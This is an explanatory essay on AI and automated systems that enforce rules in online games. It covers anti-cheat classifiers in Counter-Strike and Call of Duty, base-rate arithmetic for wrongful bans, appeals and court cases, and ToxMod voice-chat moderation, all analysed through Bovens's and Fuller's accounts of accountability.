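# AI systems as administrators and game masters of simulated worlds

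## What administrators and game masters do, and what accountability means

A virtual world is a place in software that people enter through a screen or headset. Online games are the most familiar kind, but social platforms with a shared space also count, as do scenes that a neural network generates as the user moves through them. Each world has an operator (the company or person that owns and runs it) and an administrator (whoever enforces its rules from day to day). A game may also have a game master, who decides what happens when players act and interprets the rules of play. For decades people did this work with the help of ordinary programs. AI systems now do a growing part of it, and the results affect residents, the people who spend time in these worlds.

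On 18 November 2026, the anti-cheat team of the shooter Apex Legends installed a software update that wrongly banned about 1,000 players. Adam (2026) reported in *Apex Legends* that the team switched off the faulty detection and lifted all the mistaken bans. Software can make this kind of mistake without AI, but the episode is a fair example of life under an automated administrator. Players could not see the change that altered who counted as a cheat, and the team that made the change also corrected it.

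### Five powers

A ban involves four powers, which different people or systems can hold: writing the rule, detecting a possible breach, judging whether it is one, and imposing the punishment. Virtual worlds add a fifth power that no town council has, which is deciding what is physically possible. Instead of only forbidding theft, the operator of a virtual world can change the code so that one resident cannot take an object out of another's hand.

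When something goes wrong, it matters whether the error was in detection or in judgment. In the shooter WARDOGS, AI flags suspected cheats and a person reviews each case by eye. In September 2026, a well-known streamer reported a cheat and was permanently banned. *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪* (yasimas, 2026) attributes the mix-up to the human moderator, although the headlines were about an "AI anti-cheat". Retraining the detector would therefore not have fixed the problem. The developer, Bulkhead, quickly withdrew the ban. Human review, a check by a person with the power to change an automated decision, is a safeguard, but reviewers also make errors.

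Early online worlds divided the powers between code and staff, mostly by improvisation. The best account is *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990), by two developers of Habitat, a graphical world that Lucasfilm built in the 1980s for the Commodore 64 home computer. Habitat started with very few rules. The staff had put guns in the world, so residents could shoot one another, and a victim went back home with empty pockets. Residents could also snatch things from each other's hands. They argued about whether any of this was a crime, so the staff polled them. Half thought murder had no place in Habitat, and half thought it was an important part of the fun.

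The staff changed the code so that theft and gunplay worked only outside the city limits. This made a whole class of offence impossible inside the city, so nobody had to detect, judge or punish it there. Thieves adapted by picking up things that others had put down for a moment. Some residents wanted a person to deal with what the code had missed, and the town of Populopolis elected a sheriff after a public debate among three candidates. But nobody could work out what powers a sheriff should have, such as whether he should be able to shoot anyone, anywhere, or send people to jail with a wand. The staff put a set of questions to a referendum, but the pilot closed before they could act on the answers, and the sheriff never held any of the five powers.

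Morningstar and Farmer distinguished two levels that still describe most online worlds. They wanted residents to have control at the "percipient level", which is what users see and experience. They would trust no user with access to the "infrastructure level" beneath it, the implementation that fixes the world's physics, because some residents altered their own copies of the program to cheat where the developers had relied on the player's computer to send accurate information. Modern anti-cheat software exists because of the same weakness.

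AI exercises some of the five powers more than others. It was first used for detection, which is also its most common use. In speech moderation, a model's output often serves as the judgment too, and if the operator ties a penalty to that output, punishment follows with no person involved. Operators still write most of the rules, though a language model acting as game master makes up rulings as it goes. The social network Moltbook has an AI agent as its administrator. In a generated world, such as those of Google DeepMind's Genie systems, a neural network also controls the physics, the power that Habitat's staff guarded most closely.

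### How a model reaches a decision that nobody wrote down

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a voice clip or the record of a match, to a category, usually with a score. Instead of writing out the test, engineers collect examples that people have already labelled, such as matches by known cheats and by honest players. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores agree with the labels. The operator picks a threshold score above which the system acts, perhaps by banning the player or perhaps only by queuing the case for human review. The written rule is still "no cheating", but the rule in force is a boundary encoded in the model's numbers. It may depend on a mixture of reaction time and mouse movement that nobody chose and that even the engineers would struggle to describe.

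A higher threshold for flagging produces fewer false positives (innocent people or harmless acts that the system flags) but misses more offenders. Suppose that 10,000 of a game's million players cheat, and that a classifier catches 95% of them while flagging one honest player in a thousand. It flags 9,500 cheaters and 990 honest players, so about 9% of its flags are wrong. Now suppose that only 1,000 players cheat. The same classifier at the same threshold flags 950 cheaters and 999 honest players, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A banned player therefore can't judge how likely the ban is to be a mistake from the model's accuracy alone, because that also depends on how many players cheat.

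Operators often run several detectors together, and the combination can act as an additional rule. After a wrongful ban in a test version of Call of Duty, the game's community team blamed "a unique overlap between separate detections" and said it was still working on thresholds (Parreno, 2026, *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*).

Language models make it possible to use written rules again, up to a point. A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue a text plausibly, and further training makes it follow written instructions. An operator can give it a chat message and a rule in plain English that anyone can read, then ask whether the message breaks the rule. But a phrase like "no harassment" leaves most of the hard cases open, and the model decides them according to whatever its training has made likely. A game master's job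 consists almost entirely of cases the rules leave open. For example, no rulebook covers a player who tries to bribe the ferryman with a song. The model writes an outcome, which binds everyone at the table once it enters the game state, the record of what is true in the game at a given moment.

A world model works at a lower level than an administrator or game master. It is a neural network that predicts what a world will look like next from the recent past and the user's action. Walls in an ordinary game are solid because a programmer wrote code to make them so, but a world that consists only of a world model's predictions has no such code. A wall there stops a walker because walls did so in the training data, and in an unusual spot the model may predict something else.

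Ordinary code can also produce laws that nobody intended. In Habitat, the staff mistakenly priced crystal balls at 18,000 tokens in vending machines while pawn machines bought them for 30,000. A few residents found the gap and took it for a feature of the world. The staff could look up the two prices and change one, but the developers of a world model have no such entry to look up. They can retrain the network, or put conventional software around it to hold the facts that matter most, but neither repair lets them explain to a resident why the wall gave way.

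### Accountability as a relationship

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition of accountability strict enough to show whether European Union officials answer to anybody. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he limited it to a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliament, auditor or journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

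Scholars have disputed the last part, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only giving out information. He prefers the softer word "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still get wrongs put right. A forum's power to block or amend a decision also counts, so consequences can include a resident override, a procedure by which residents can suspend, reverse or replace an administrator's decision.

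This definition excludes much of what operators offer in place of accountability. Transparency does not qualify, because no particular forum has to scrutinize a published report. Nor does consultation, because it gathers views before a decision, whereas an actor gives account afterwards. Habitat's polls and referendum were therefore participation. Although they were generous for their time, they did not oblige the staff to explain their decisions to anyone.

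A recent case from Brazil has nearly all the parts of accountability. Electronic Arts banned a player of the shooter Battlefield 6 on 28 July 2026 and again on 30 August. The player appealed through the company's support system and got no explanation, "just three dots", as quoted in *Battlefield 6 Player Sues EA for Allegedly Wrongfully Banning Their Account* (Co, 2026). When asked again later, the company said only that the ban was for cheating. The player, who is a lawyer, then went to a small-claims court with system logs meant to show that the computer had no cheating software. The court annulled the bans and ordered the company to restore the account with its purchases and progress, according to WinFuture's *Permanentbann aufgehoben* (2026). It left the company free to ban the player again if it could prove a real breach.

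Whether software or a person decided those bans is not public. That hardly matters for Bovens's purposes, because what was missing was a forum. The player had to appeal to the same company that had imposed the ban, and it gave no reasons. In court, the company had to defend its conduct before someone who could overrule it, and by the player's account it brought no solid evidence. Co points out that the ruling rests on Brazilian law. The ruling also depended on a claimant who could argue the case without paying a lawyer, which few banned players can do.

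AI makes it harder to say who the actor is. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's actions that an outsider cannot tell whom to blame. One answer is corporate responsibility, which holds the organisation itself responsible. Others blame the person at the top, any member, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. An AI administrator adds more contributors, among them the company that trained the model, the people who labelled its examples and the employee who set the threshold. The model itself is a poor candidate for the actor. A language model can produce a fluent justification of a ban, but the text need not describe what caused the ban, and it is hard to see what consequence the model could face. Corporate responsibility looks like the most workable of Bovens's answers here, with the operator answering for whatever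 its models do.

### Eight requirements for rules

A forum also needs a standard to judge by. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller proposed one that covers the form of rules and leaves their content open. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he tells of an invented king, Rex, who sets out to make law and fails in eight ways. Each failure gives a requirement, and Fuller thought that a system that completely fails any one of them should not be called a legal system. The examples on the right apply the eight requirements to virtual worlds.

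| Requirement | What it asks | How an AI administrator could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | There are rules, and not just one ruling after another | A game master model settles each dispute afresh |
| Promulgation | The people bound by the rules can find them | The operator keeps a list of forbidden words secret |
| No abuse of retroactive rules | Today's rule does not condemn yesterday's conduct | The operator runs a new classifier over old recordings and punishes what it finds |
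| Clarity | People can understand the rules | The real test is a boundary among millions of numbers |
| No contradictions | Obeying one rule does not break another | A quest requires a phrase that the chat filter punishes |
| Nothing impossible | People are able to comply | A detector flags the jerky movement that a bad connection causes |
| Constancy | Rules do not change so often that people lose their bearings | The operator replaces the model every few weeks without notice |
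| Congruence | Officials apply the rules as announced | The rule forbids cheating, and the software bans people who did not cheat |

The Apex Legends bans were a failure of congruence, because the administration of the rule against cheating did not match its text. The rule itself did not need to be improved.

Operators' best counter-argument to promulgation, Fuller's requirement that rules be published, is that makers of cheating software will also read whatever they publish about how they catch cheats. The requirement can accommodate much of this objection because it covers rules and applies little to methods of enforcement. A state, for example, publishes its speed limits without listing where its patrols are. Rule and method are harder to separate when a classifier detects the cheating. If the classifier's learned boundary determines in practice who is a cheat, hiding the method also hides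 part of the rule. One solution would be a private forum that can inspect the evidence.

Both standards come from thinking about governments, and an operator may object that a game is a private service which people can leave. But they may lose a lot by leaving. The Battlefield player stood to lose everything bought and earned on the account. The objection is stronger for game masters, because their players often want to be surprised and would not want a published rule behind every twist. Generality and promulgation therefore matter most where a resident can lose an account, and much less where the harm is to a character within the game.

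Bovens and Fuller between them yield four questions to put to every case:

- **Who sets the rule?** This includes whoever chose the training examples and the threshold, as well as whoever wrote the terms of service.
- **Who applies it?** Detection, judgment and punishment may each have a different answer, as they did in WARDOGS.
- **Who can see why?** A resident may get a reason, a category such as "cheating", or three dots. An auditor may have an audit log, a record of decisions and their inputs that lets someone else check them later.
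- **Who can reverse it?** For the 1,000 Apex Legends players it was the team that had made the mistake, and for the Battlefield player it was a judge. Habitat's residents had a sheriff, who could reverse nothing.

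## Anti-cheat bans in Counter-Strike and Call of Duty

Most cheating in shooters involves either an aimbot, which moves the player's crosshair onto an opponent, or a wallhack, which shows opponents through walls. Both do great damage in Counter-Strike, a series by the American company Valve, because a few shots kill and much depends on teams not knowing each other's positions. Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, fights the same programs. Both companies use several detection methods at once, and each method produces its own kind of mistake.

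### What the software looks at

The oldest method is to look for the cheat itself. Software on the player's computer or the game's server searches for traces of known cheats, as Valve Anti-Cheat (VAC) has done for years. A match is strong evidence, since an honest player has little reason to run an aimbot, though the search can mistake a harmless program for a forbidden one. The method's main weakness is that cheat makers keep changing their programs. In a 2018 talk described in Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, the Valve programmer John McDonald called the routine of writing a detection, watching cheat makers get round it and writing another "the treadmill of work". Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), the current version at the time, shared so much code with the older Half-Life 2 that a cheat from 2005 needed only five to ten minutes of changes to work in it.

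A second layer monitors the operating system. The system's kernel controls what every other program can see and do, so a cheat that runs there can hide from ordinary software. Most commercial cheats run in the kernel, according to *Ensuring Fair Play* (2026), a statement by Embark, the studio behind the shooter ARC Raiders. Activision says that Ricochet, its anti-cheat system for Call of Duty, has a kernel driver on PCs that starts with the game and shuts down when the player leaves. Black Ops 7, the 2025 game in the series, also required Secure Boot, which checks that the PC started up with trusted software, and a security chip that can confirm the result. Activision may keep players who fail such checks in separate matches instead of banning them, Techopedia reported.

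The third layer looks for signs of cheating in how someone plays, without inspecting their computer. A cheat has to affect the match to be useful, and the server keeps a record of the match. *XGUARDIAN*, by Zhang, Sun and Qian, describes a research system that uses only the vertical and horizontal angles of the player's view, known as pitch and yaw. For each kill, XGuardian traces the crosshair's path over a short period around the event and calculates its speed, acceleration and changes of direction. A neural network then classifies the path. The researchers tested the system on Counter-Strike 2 matches with 5,486 players, using a gaming platform's labels for who had cheated. At best, it caught 90.7% of the cheats, with a false-positive rate of 4.1%. The test treated the platform's labels as correct, including any that were wrong.

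XGuardian also explains its scores, using a method from cooperative game theory. The method divides the difference between the model's baseline score and a player's score among the inputs. If the baseline were 0.05 and a player scored 0.95, sudden acceleration might account for 0.60 of the difference and speed for the other 0.30. A reviewer can then go straight to the suspicious seconds instead of watching hours of replay. But this explains only why the model gave a high score, not whether the player cheated, because an honest player's flick of the wrist could produce the same acceleration.

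### How Valve's model learned from jurors

Valve used people to judge replays long before it had a model for the task. From 2012, CS:GO's Overwatch system (unrelated to the Blizzard game of that name) sent recordings of suspects to experienced players. PCGamesN reported that these reviewers volunteered and that Valve chose among them based on factors such as wins, hours played and account age. Each reviewer watched eight anonymised rounds and decided whether they proved an offence "beyond a reasonable doubt", in the words of the Counter-Strike Wiki.

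Valve combined jurors' votes with a naive Bayes model, which treats each vote as a separate piece of evidence, and convicted only at about 99.8% confidence, or odds of 499 to 1. A simple majority was not enough. For example, if a juror were nine times as likely to vote guilty on a real cheat as on an honest player, each guilty vote would multiply the odds by nine. Starting from even odds, two guilty votes would give 81 to 1, and three would give 729 to 1, which is enough to convict. The model's weakness is that it assumes the votes are independent. All the jurors watch the same clip, so an honest player who is playing unusually well could fool all three for the same reason.

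In 2016 McDonald noticed that CS:GO players were talking about little except cheating. Valve already had years of verdicts, each attached to the recording the jurors had seen, that it could use to train a classifier. The engineers represented each shot by the weapon, the distance, the result, and the movement of the player's aim from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after it. Their model, VACnet, took 140 shots from eight rounds and estimated the chance that a juror would convict the player. McDonald chose the number of shots and the timings "sort of purely capriciously".

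PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* reported the results McDonald presented at the Game Developers Conference in San Francisco in March 2018. Overwatch jurors convicted in 15–30% of the cases that came from player reports and 80–95% of those that came from VACnet. After Valve quietly added VACnet to a two-against-two mode, the conviction rate there was 99% for a while because cheaters did not yet know about it.

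These rates measure agreement with jurors, not accuracy. Valve had trained the model to predict jurors' decisions, so a subtle cheat that fooled the jurors would also have taught the model that such play was clean. The rates do roughly indicate how much the jurors mattered. Jurors declined to convict between 5 and 20 of every hundred players VACnet referred, and a system that issued bans without jurors would have banned those players too. Some of them were surely cheats whom cautious jurors let off.

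Valve deliberately left the verdict to people. A VAC ban was permanent, shut the player out of 98% of CS:GO's servers and left a lasting mark on their account with Steam, Valve's game store. McDonald was unwilling to ban anyone on a model's confidence alone. Small error rates also mattered at VACnet's scale. The system used some 1,700 processors to check about 600,000 ten-player matches a day. If it had wrongly flagged one honest appearance in a million, that would still have meant six innocent suspects a day, or about 2,200 a year.

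The arrangement changed after Counter-Strike 2 replaced CS:GO in September 2023. VACnet's successor, VAC Live, can cancel a match as soon as it detects a cheat, which leaves jurors no time to review it. Overwatch returned in April 2024 for "trusted partners", Dot Esports reported, and in August 2026 for a small number of ordinary players. It is now called the VACNet Labeling System, according to PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026). Testers watch brief scenes flagged as suspicious and answer four questions to identify aim assistance, wallhacks, scripts that automate jumping, and bots. *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2* (Понікарчик, 2026) explains that their answers help train the model and have no direct effect on the suspect.

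So a juror in 2018 could save a particular person from a ban, while a tester in 2026 can only make a later version of the model less likely to flag someone similar. Players no longer judge cases, but their labels still help set the boundary between honest play and cheating. Valve's enforcement has also become much more effective against blatant cheaters. In December 2026, GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that they had almost disappeared from Counter-Strike 2, after once being present in one match in three.

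### Ricochet and the ban on FormaL

Activision decides Call of Duty bans itself. The company announced its Ricochet anti-cheat system and kernel driver in 2021, and two years later added machine learning to its detection on players' machines and on its servers, according to Call of Duty's *RICOCHET* (2023). David Andrews, Activision's senior director of game security, told the games site IGN in September 2026 that automated systems issue the vast majority of bans and that people have reviewed those systems, according to GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026). The security team can also examine a player's inputs during a match, long-term changes in statistics such as the ratio of kills to deaths, and a full reconstruction of the match.

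Andrews contrasted reviewed systems with a person making every decision from scratch, which suggests that staff check a detection method and its results, then let it ban players by itself without necessarily looking at each case. A method that is right 999 times in 1,000 could easily pass such a review, and the one innocent player would be banned although nobody had watched the match. Under Valve's old arrangement, by contrast, jurors looked at every case that VACnet sent them.

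Activision can penalize suspected cheaters before deciding whether they cheated, by putting them into limited matchmaking, which players call a shadow ban. According to PC Gamer's *For COD's sake*, this can mean worse matches, lobbies full of cheaters, or no matches at all, for a few days to a couple of weeks. Enough reports from other players can trigger a shadow ban, even against someone innocent. Reports are a weak basis for a penalty, since Activision's own anti-cheat team, Ricochet, found that most are mistaken (Parreno, 2025, *Team Ricochet Reveals Most Call Of Duty Cheating Reports Are Mistaken*). Valve used a gentler system in CS:GO, where it predicted each player's chance of a future ban with a Trust Score and grouped players with similar scores together.

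Activision wrongly banned FormaL, a professional player for the team OpTic, during the test of Modern Warfare 4, and blamed the error on an "overlap between separate detections". OpTic complained in public that FormaL had been banned "for playing too well", and Activision quickly lifted the ban. The company later announced that it had fixed the underlying fault (Parreno, 2026, *RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player Ban*).

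Combining detectors protects honest players best when the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. If each of two such detectors flags one honest player in a thousand, both will flag only one in a million. But mistakes are often related. A professional aims unusually fast and also wins unusually often, so one person's talent can set off two detectors that the engineers had treated as independent. This is a plausible explanation of FormaL's case, but Activision did not name the detections that overlapped.

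Parreno wondered whether a player without an audience would have been treated the same way as FormaL, who had a famous team to speak up for him. The news account CharlieIntel pointed out that the Ricochet team had never admitted to a false ban before, although Hitmarker's *Activision patches anti-cheat workaround used to ban innocent Call of Duty players* reports that Activision had earlier restored a "small number" of wrongly banned accounts.

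One faulty detection had caused all of the roughly 1,000 Apex Legends bans, so the developer, Respawn, could reverse them together, and the players did not need to be famous to have their bans lifted. Respawn did not identify the detection. *Apex Legends Reverses About 1,000 Incorrect Bans After Anti-Cheat Error* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that Respawn's system for banning hardware had also wrongly flagged certain devices, which got in the way of lifting bans from people whose accounts cheaters had taken over. Valve reversed a batch of its own mistaken bans in December 2025, according to *Counter Strike 2 December 9, 2025 Patch Notes* (Times of Games, 2025).

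Mistakes that come in batches are easy to find because the operator's own figures show a sudden jump in bans after an update. When a working detector wrongly flags one honest player with an odd style, the operator will learn of the mistake only if the player appeals and somebody examines the case properly. Human review doesn't guarantee a proper examination, since a person had looked at the WARDOGS case and still got it wrong. The chief executive apologised, as yasimas reported, and the ban was simple to retract once everyone could see who the streamer was.

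### How many bans are wrong?

Nobody outside a publisher can count its wrongful bans, but simple arithmetic gives a sense of what to expect. Let *c* be the share of accounts that cheat, *d* the share of cheats that a system catches, and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags. If every flag leads to a ban, then:

share of bans that are wrong = *f*(1 − *c*) / [*f*(1 − *c*) + *dc*]

The table applies this to an imaginary game with 10 million accounts. In the first two columns, the system catches 90% of cheaters and flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. The third column uses the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for XGuardian.

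| | 1% of accounts cheat | 0.1% of accounts cheat | 1% cheat, XGuardian's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that cheat | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Cheats banned | 90,000 | 9,000 | 90,700 |
| Innocent accounts banned | 9,900 | 9,990 | 405,900 |
| Share of bans that are wrong | about 10% | about 53% | about 82% |

The third column shows that, at XGuardian's false-positive rate of 4.1%, most of the players it flagged would be innocent. It therefore makes sense only for choosing what a reviewer should watch, which is why its explanations matter. Even the system in the second column would need to improve a great deal before it could ban players unsupervised. For only 1% of its bans to be wrong, it could flag no more than about one innocent account in 110,000.

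Of the first two columns, the second seems closer to a real game. Activision claimed that 99% of matches in the Black Ops 7 test were free of cheaters, according to PC Gamer's *Activision anti-cheat team goes on another victory lap* (2025). If each match has 12 players and the remaining 1% of matches have one cheater each, cheaters account for about one in 1,200 player appearances. This is a rough estimate at best, because Activision can count only the cheaters it knows about. Cheaters who are soon banned also appear in few matches, so their share of accounts could be higher. Andrews also conceded that professionals and streamers at the top of ranked play meet more cheaters than the average player does.

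Because Valve's recent success has left fewer cheaters to catch, the same detector at the same threshold will produce a larger share of wrong bans. An operator that has just reduced cheating should therefore raise its threshold for a ban, though this may seem like the worst time to relax enforcement.

The formula also assumes that all innocent players face the same risk, which is probably untrue. Very skilled players look more like aimbots than beginners do. Players with disabilities may use special controllers, and since the official ones are expensive, many buy obscure devices that cheaters also use. Embark calls this one of the harder problems in anti-cheat. Its systems try to tell honest use from abuse by looking for signs of intent in a player's inputs.

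### What an appeal checks

An appeal can address whether the anti-cheat system issued the ban to this account on the stated ground, or whether the ban was justified. A support agent can settle the first question by looking up a record, and the answer will nearly always be yes.

In 2022, Activision rejected a ban appeal from a player called b00lin, who had spent 36 hours in a test version of Modern Warfare 2. According to the reply quoted by PC Gamer, the company had "confirmed with our security team" that it had banned the account for unauthorised software and manipulation of game data. The ban would stand because b00lin had been "the account holder at the time of the infraction". Activision thus assumed the infraction that b00lin was disputing. By the same reasoning, a player whose account had been hijacked would also stay banned, whereas Respawn has been lifting bans for hijacking victims.

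In November 2026, Activision publicly gave evidence for a ban after the player protested. The player, AnYP, wrote that he had never used cheats, scripts or other forbidden programs, and asked for a thorough manual review instead of an automated reply. Call of Duty's community account responded with a video clip, described the behaviour in it as abnormal, and said the player's account had been in 16 "boosting" lobbies (Z0RN, 2026, *Gebannte Spieler beteuern ihre Unschuld, dann folgt der Video-Clip*). Boosting means rigging matches to inflate one's progress or statistics. It needs no cheating software, so AnYP had denied a different offence.

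This was a much better answer than b00lin's, because it included a charge and evidence that AnYP or anyone else could dispute. But it was an odd way to run an appeal, since Activision chose the clip, judged it, and published it to an audience that was enjoying the spectacle. A private message at the start with the same contents would have done more good. *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that Andrews took questions from players on Reddit two weeks later, on topics including limited matchmaking and the role of AI. The players could ask questions, as Bovens's forum does, but they had no power over what followed.

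Embark has made the firmest promise of human review, stating in May 2026 that a person on its team reviews every ban appeal in ARC Raiders and that the process "isn't automated". It also uses appeals to test and refine its detection models, so a successful appeal might protect other players. In the same statement, Embark admitted that its agents have to send pre-written responses for consistency, so a player who receives one can't tell how carefully the reviewer examined the case. The promise would be easier to believe if Embark published how many appeals succeed, or if the replies at least named the kind of evidence behind the ban.

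### Secret thresholds and the player's need for evidence

Operators have a serious reason to say little about how they detect cheating. Cheats are a business worth $8.5 billion, according to *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight* (Kicevski, 2026), and Activision says its campaign against sellers has disrupted more than 375 resale operations. Andrews pointed out that every ban already gives cheat makers some information about how the system caught them. A published threshold would give them far more. If sellers knew the accuracy level at which the system acted, they could program an aimbot to miss just often enough to stay under it. Honest players would gain little from knowing the threshold in everyday play, since they aren't trying to stay under it.

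McDonald's talk is the best evidence that anti-cheat systems do not need total secrecy. He spent forty minutes explaining VACnet's inputs to a room of developers and a livestream audience, confident that this would not break the system. If cheat makers learned to hide cheating during the three-quarters of a second that VACnet examined around each shot, he reasoned, jurors would still recognise it, and their verdicts would go into the next round of training. Valve could also widen the window and retrain the model in about six hours. According to the talk's abstract, GDC Vault's *Robocalypse Now*, the approach reduced certain kinds of cheat by a factor of one hundred. Zhang and colleagues went further and released XGuardian's code and data after finding it "somewhat robust" against players who try to deceive it.

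But McDonald did not extend this openness to VAC's search for known cheats, where disclosing a detection shows a cheat maker exactly what to change. The argument for secrecy is therefore strong for that search, but weaker for a model that the operator keeps retraining. Even with such a model, there is more reason to keep the current threshold secret than to withhold the general method or the replay of the match that led to a ban.

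b00lin's case shows the cost of keeping everything back. Whenever b00lin asked for proof of the forbidden software, Activision answered that providing it would be a security risk. b00lin had asked for the program's name, the internet address involved and the way the program had altered the game, and argued that any cheat maker would know all this already. That is only partly convincing. A cheat maker knows its own product but may not know which version Activision can detect, and could find out by cheating on a spare account, appealing, and reading the reasons. An honest player, on the other hand, can hardly rebut an accusation against an unnamed program. b00lin was left guessing at ordinary software for mice and video streaming, and still does not know what caused the ban.

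According to b00lin, a UK court eventually settled the matter. Activision did not respond to a first claim for the price of the game, so b00lin won by default. The company paid but kept the ban, arguing that the court had ordered nothing else. b00lin then brought a second claim over the ban itself. Activision's lawyers arrived without concrete evidence of cheating, perhaps because the security team would not show it even to them. The judge found that Activision was the party in breach of contract and ordered it to lift the suspension and pay £711 in costs. The game account was clear in January 2025, after 763 days. The ruling means that Activision could not justify the ban with the evidence it was willing to produce, but it doesn't prove that b00lin never cheated.

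Brazilian courts have reached similar results. Besides the Battlefield 6 ruling, a court in Campinas ordered Activision to pay a player R$8,000 over a three-month block on a Call of Duty: Mobile account. The player said the block came without a detailed explanation. Activision could still appeal, according to Mundo Gamer's *Activision sentenced to pay R$ 8 thousand for arbitrary ban in CoD*.

Before the second claim, b00lin had offered to sign a confidentiality agreement with Activision and have an independent third party help resolve the dispute. Activision declined. The usual case for secrecy does not explain that refusal well, because a third party bound to confidentiality would not help cheat makers. A lawsuit may also be worse for the company, since players can then demand documents on detection methods, training and internal discussions of false positives, as the law firm Fenwick warned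 studios in *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems Could Become the Next Wave* (2026).

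## Voice chat moderation in Call of Duty

Abuse in voice chat is harder to define than the use of an aimbot, because the same words can be an insult, a joke between friends or a slur that the speaker's own community has reclaimed. Since August 2023, Activision has used ToxMod, a program made by the Boston start-up Modulate, to look for abuse in Call of Duty voice chat. Modulate began with software that changed how a player's voice sounded. *Hearing the Problem* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a teaching case from New York University, reports that game studios asked whether the software could make every woman sound male, to shield women from harassment. Mike Pappas, Modulate's chief executive, did not want innocent players to have to hide who they were, so his team set out to detect the harassment instead.

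### From the microphone to a mute

Olaizola Rosenblat's case includes an invented conversation in a Call of Duty lobby, where a recruiter for a white supremacist group is befriending a 13-year-old. When a Hispanic player challenges the recruiter's conspiracy theories, the recruiter shouts a racial slur and tells him to go back where he came from, and the Hispanic player leaves.

ToxMod starts with triage because audio is expensive to analyse. Pappas says one hour of it can cost as much as millions of tokens (word fragments) of text. The program lightly scans live speech for early signals, such as shouting, crying, a player who has gone unusually quiet, or an adult drawing a child into a private conversation. The shouted slur would probably qualify. Most speech goes no further than this stage, which Modulate also presents as a privacy protection.

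The second stage examines the selected audio closely, but accounts differ on whether it involves transcription. Olaizola Rosenblat writes that the models analyse voice clips directly instead of transcribing them. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) lists transcribed content, emotion and volume among ToxMod's inputs. Modulate's *Prosocial Voice in Call of Duty®: Warzone™*, a study of friendly speech in the winter of 2025–26, also relied on transcripts. ToxMod most likely transcribes the clips that pass triage and combines the words with features of the sound, which might reveal, for example, that "nice shot" was sarcastic.

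The analysis also covers slang, cultural references and the course of the conversation, according to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation on the Call of Duty Player Experience*. In the invented lobby, the age gap, the extremist ideas and an invitation to a private server all raise the severity score. ToxMod ranks the incidents and sends recordings and transcripts of the worst to the operator's moderators. Each operator decides what counts as a violation. Grand Theft Auto Online, which also uses ToxMod, sets the threshold at a score of 15.0, as Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online* explains.

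The usual penalty in Call of Duty is a mute that applies everywhere in the game and can cover text as well as voice. Activision restricts repeat offenders further.

### Who decides on the penalty

Before ToxMod, the answer was simple. Moderators could mute a player after confirming another player's report, as Activision (2022) described.

According to answers Activision published for players when ToxMod arrived on 30 August 2023, the system "only submits reports about toxic behavior", with a category and a severity rating, and Activision decides what to do about them. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* took this to mean that a person would, in theory, judge each complaint. *Addressing online harms in real-time*, by the law firm Linklaters, said the tool would "automatically moderate" behaviour. Activision's wording is compatible with both descriptions, since a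 company can decide through an employee or through a program that mutes anyone above a threshold. Modulate's account of the first trial does mention action by moderators.

The wording became vaguer in January 2024, when Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024) announced penalties for disruptive voice chat on more than 2 million accounts. If the system detects a violation that leads to a restriction, "players are muted globally", which leaves out who mutes them. In October 2024, Digital Trends still described a team of people making the decisions. In Olaizola Rosenblat's 2025 scenario, the system restricts the recruiter's communication immediately, and a moderator reviews the case afterwards. This is a third arrangement, but an invented example is weak evidence of what Activision does.

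By November 2025, ToxMod was part of a "detection layer" connected to Activision's own enforcement systems, according to Activision's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025). The company had issued 8.3 million penalties in about a year for offensive voice chat, text chat and usernames, or roughly 22,000 a day. At one minute per case, 46 moderators working eight-hour days could handle them all, so the volume doesn't rule out a human decision in every case, though a minute is little time to understand an argument between strangers.

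Activision has made the final decision throughout, but since January 2024 it has been unclear whether an employee hears the clip before the mute begins. Activision's current rules do not settle this. In its *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy*, Activision promises that the security team validates "detection methods" before enforcement, and on a separate support page it promises that the team reviews "all infractions" first. Only the second promise would rule out automatic mutes like Activision's automatic bans for cheating. Modulate is more definite about Grand Theft Auto Online, saying that human moderators evaluate the results and choose the penalties.

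### What the published percentages count

Activision and Modulate have published encouraging figures. Three of the six in the table come from Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (October 2024).

| Result | What it counts | Period and region | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% fall | Players exposed to severe voice abuse | From November 2023 to January 2024, worldwide except Asia (disputed) | Earlier period |
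| 8% fall | Repeat offenders, month over month | From the August 2023 rollout to January 2024 | Earlier month |
| 43% fall | Exposure to disruptive voice chat | January to October 2024, outside Asia | January 2024 |
| 67% fall | Repeat offenders in voice chat | June to October 2024, in Modern Warfare III and Warzone | Before a change in enforcement |
| 80% | Penalised players who did not reoffend | From launch to July 2024 | None |
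| 28% rise | Probably active players after 21 days | North American trial, autumn 2023 | Control group |

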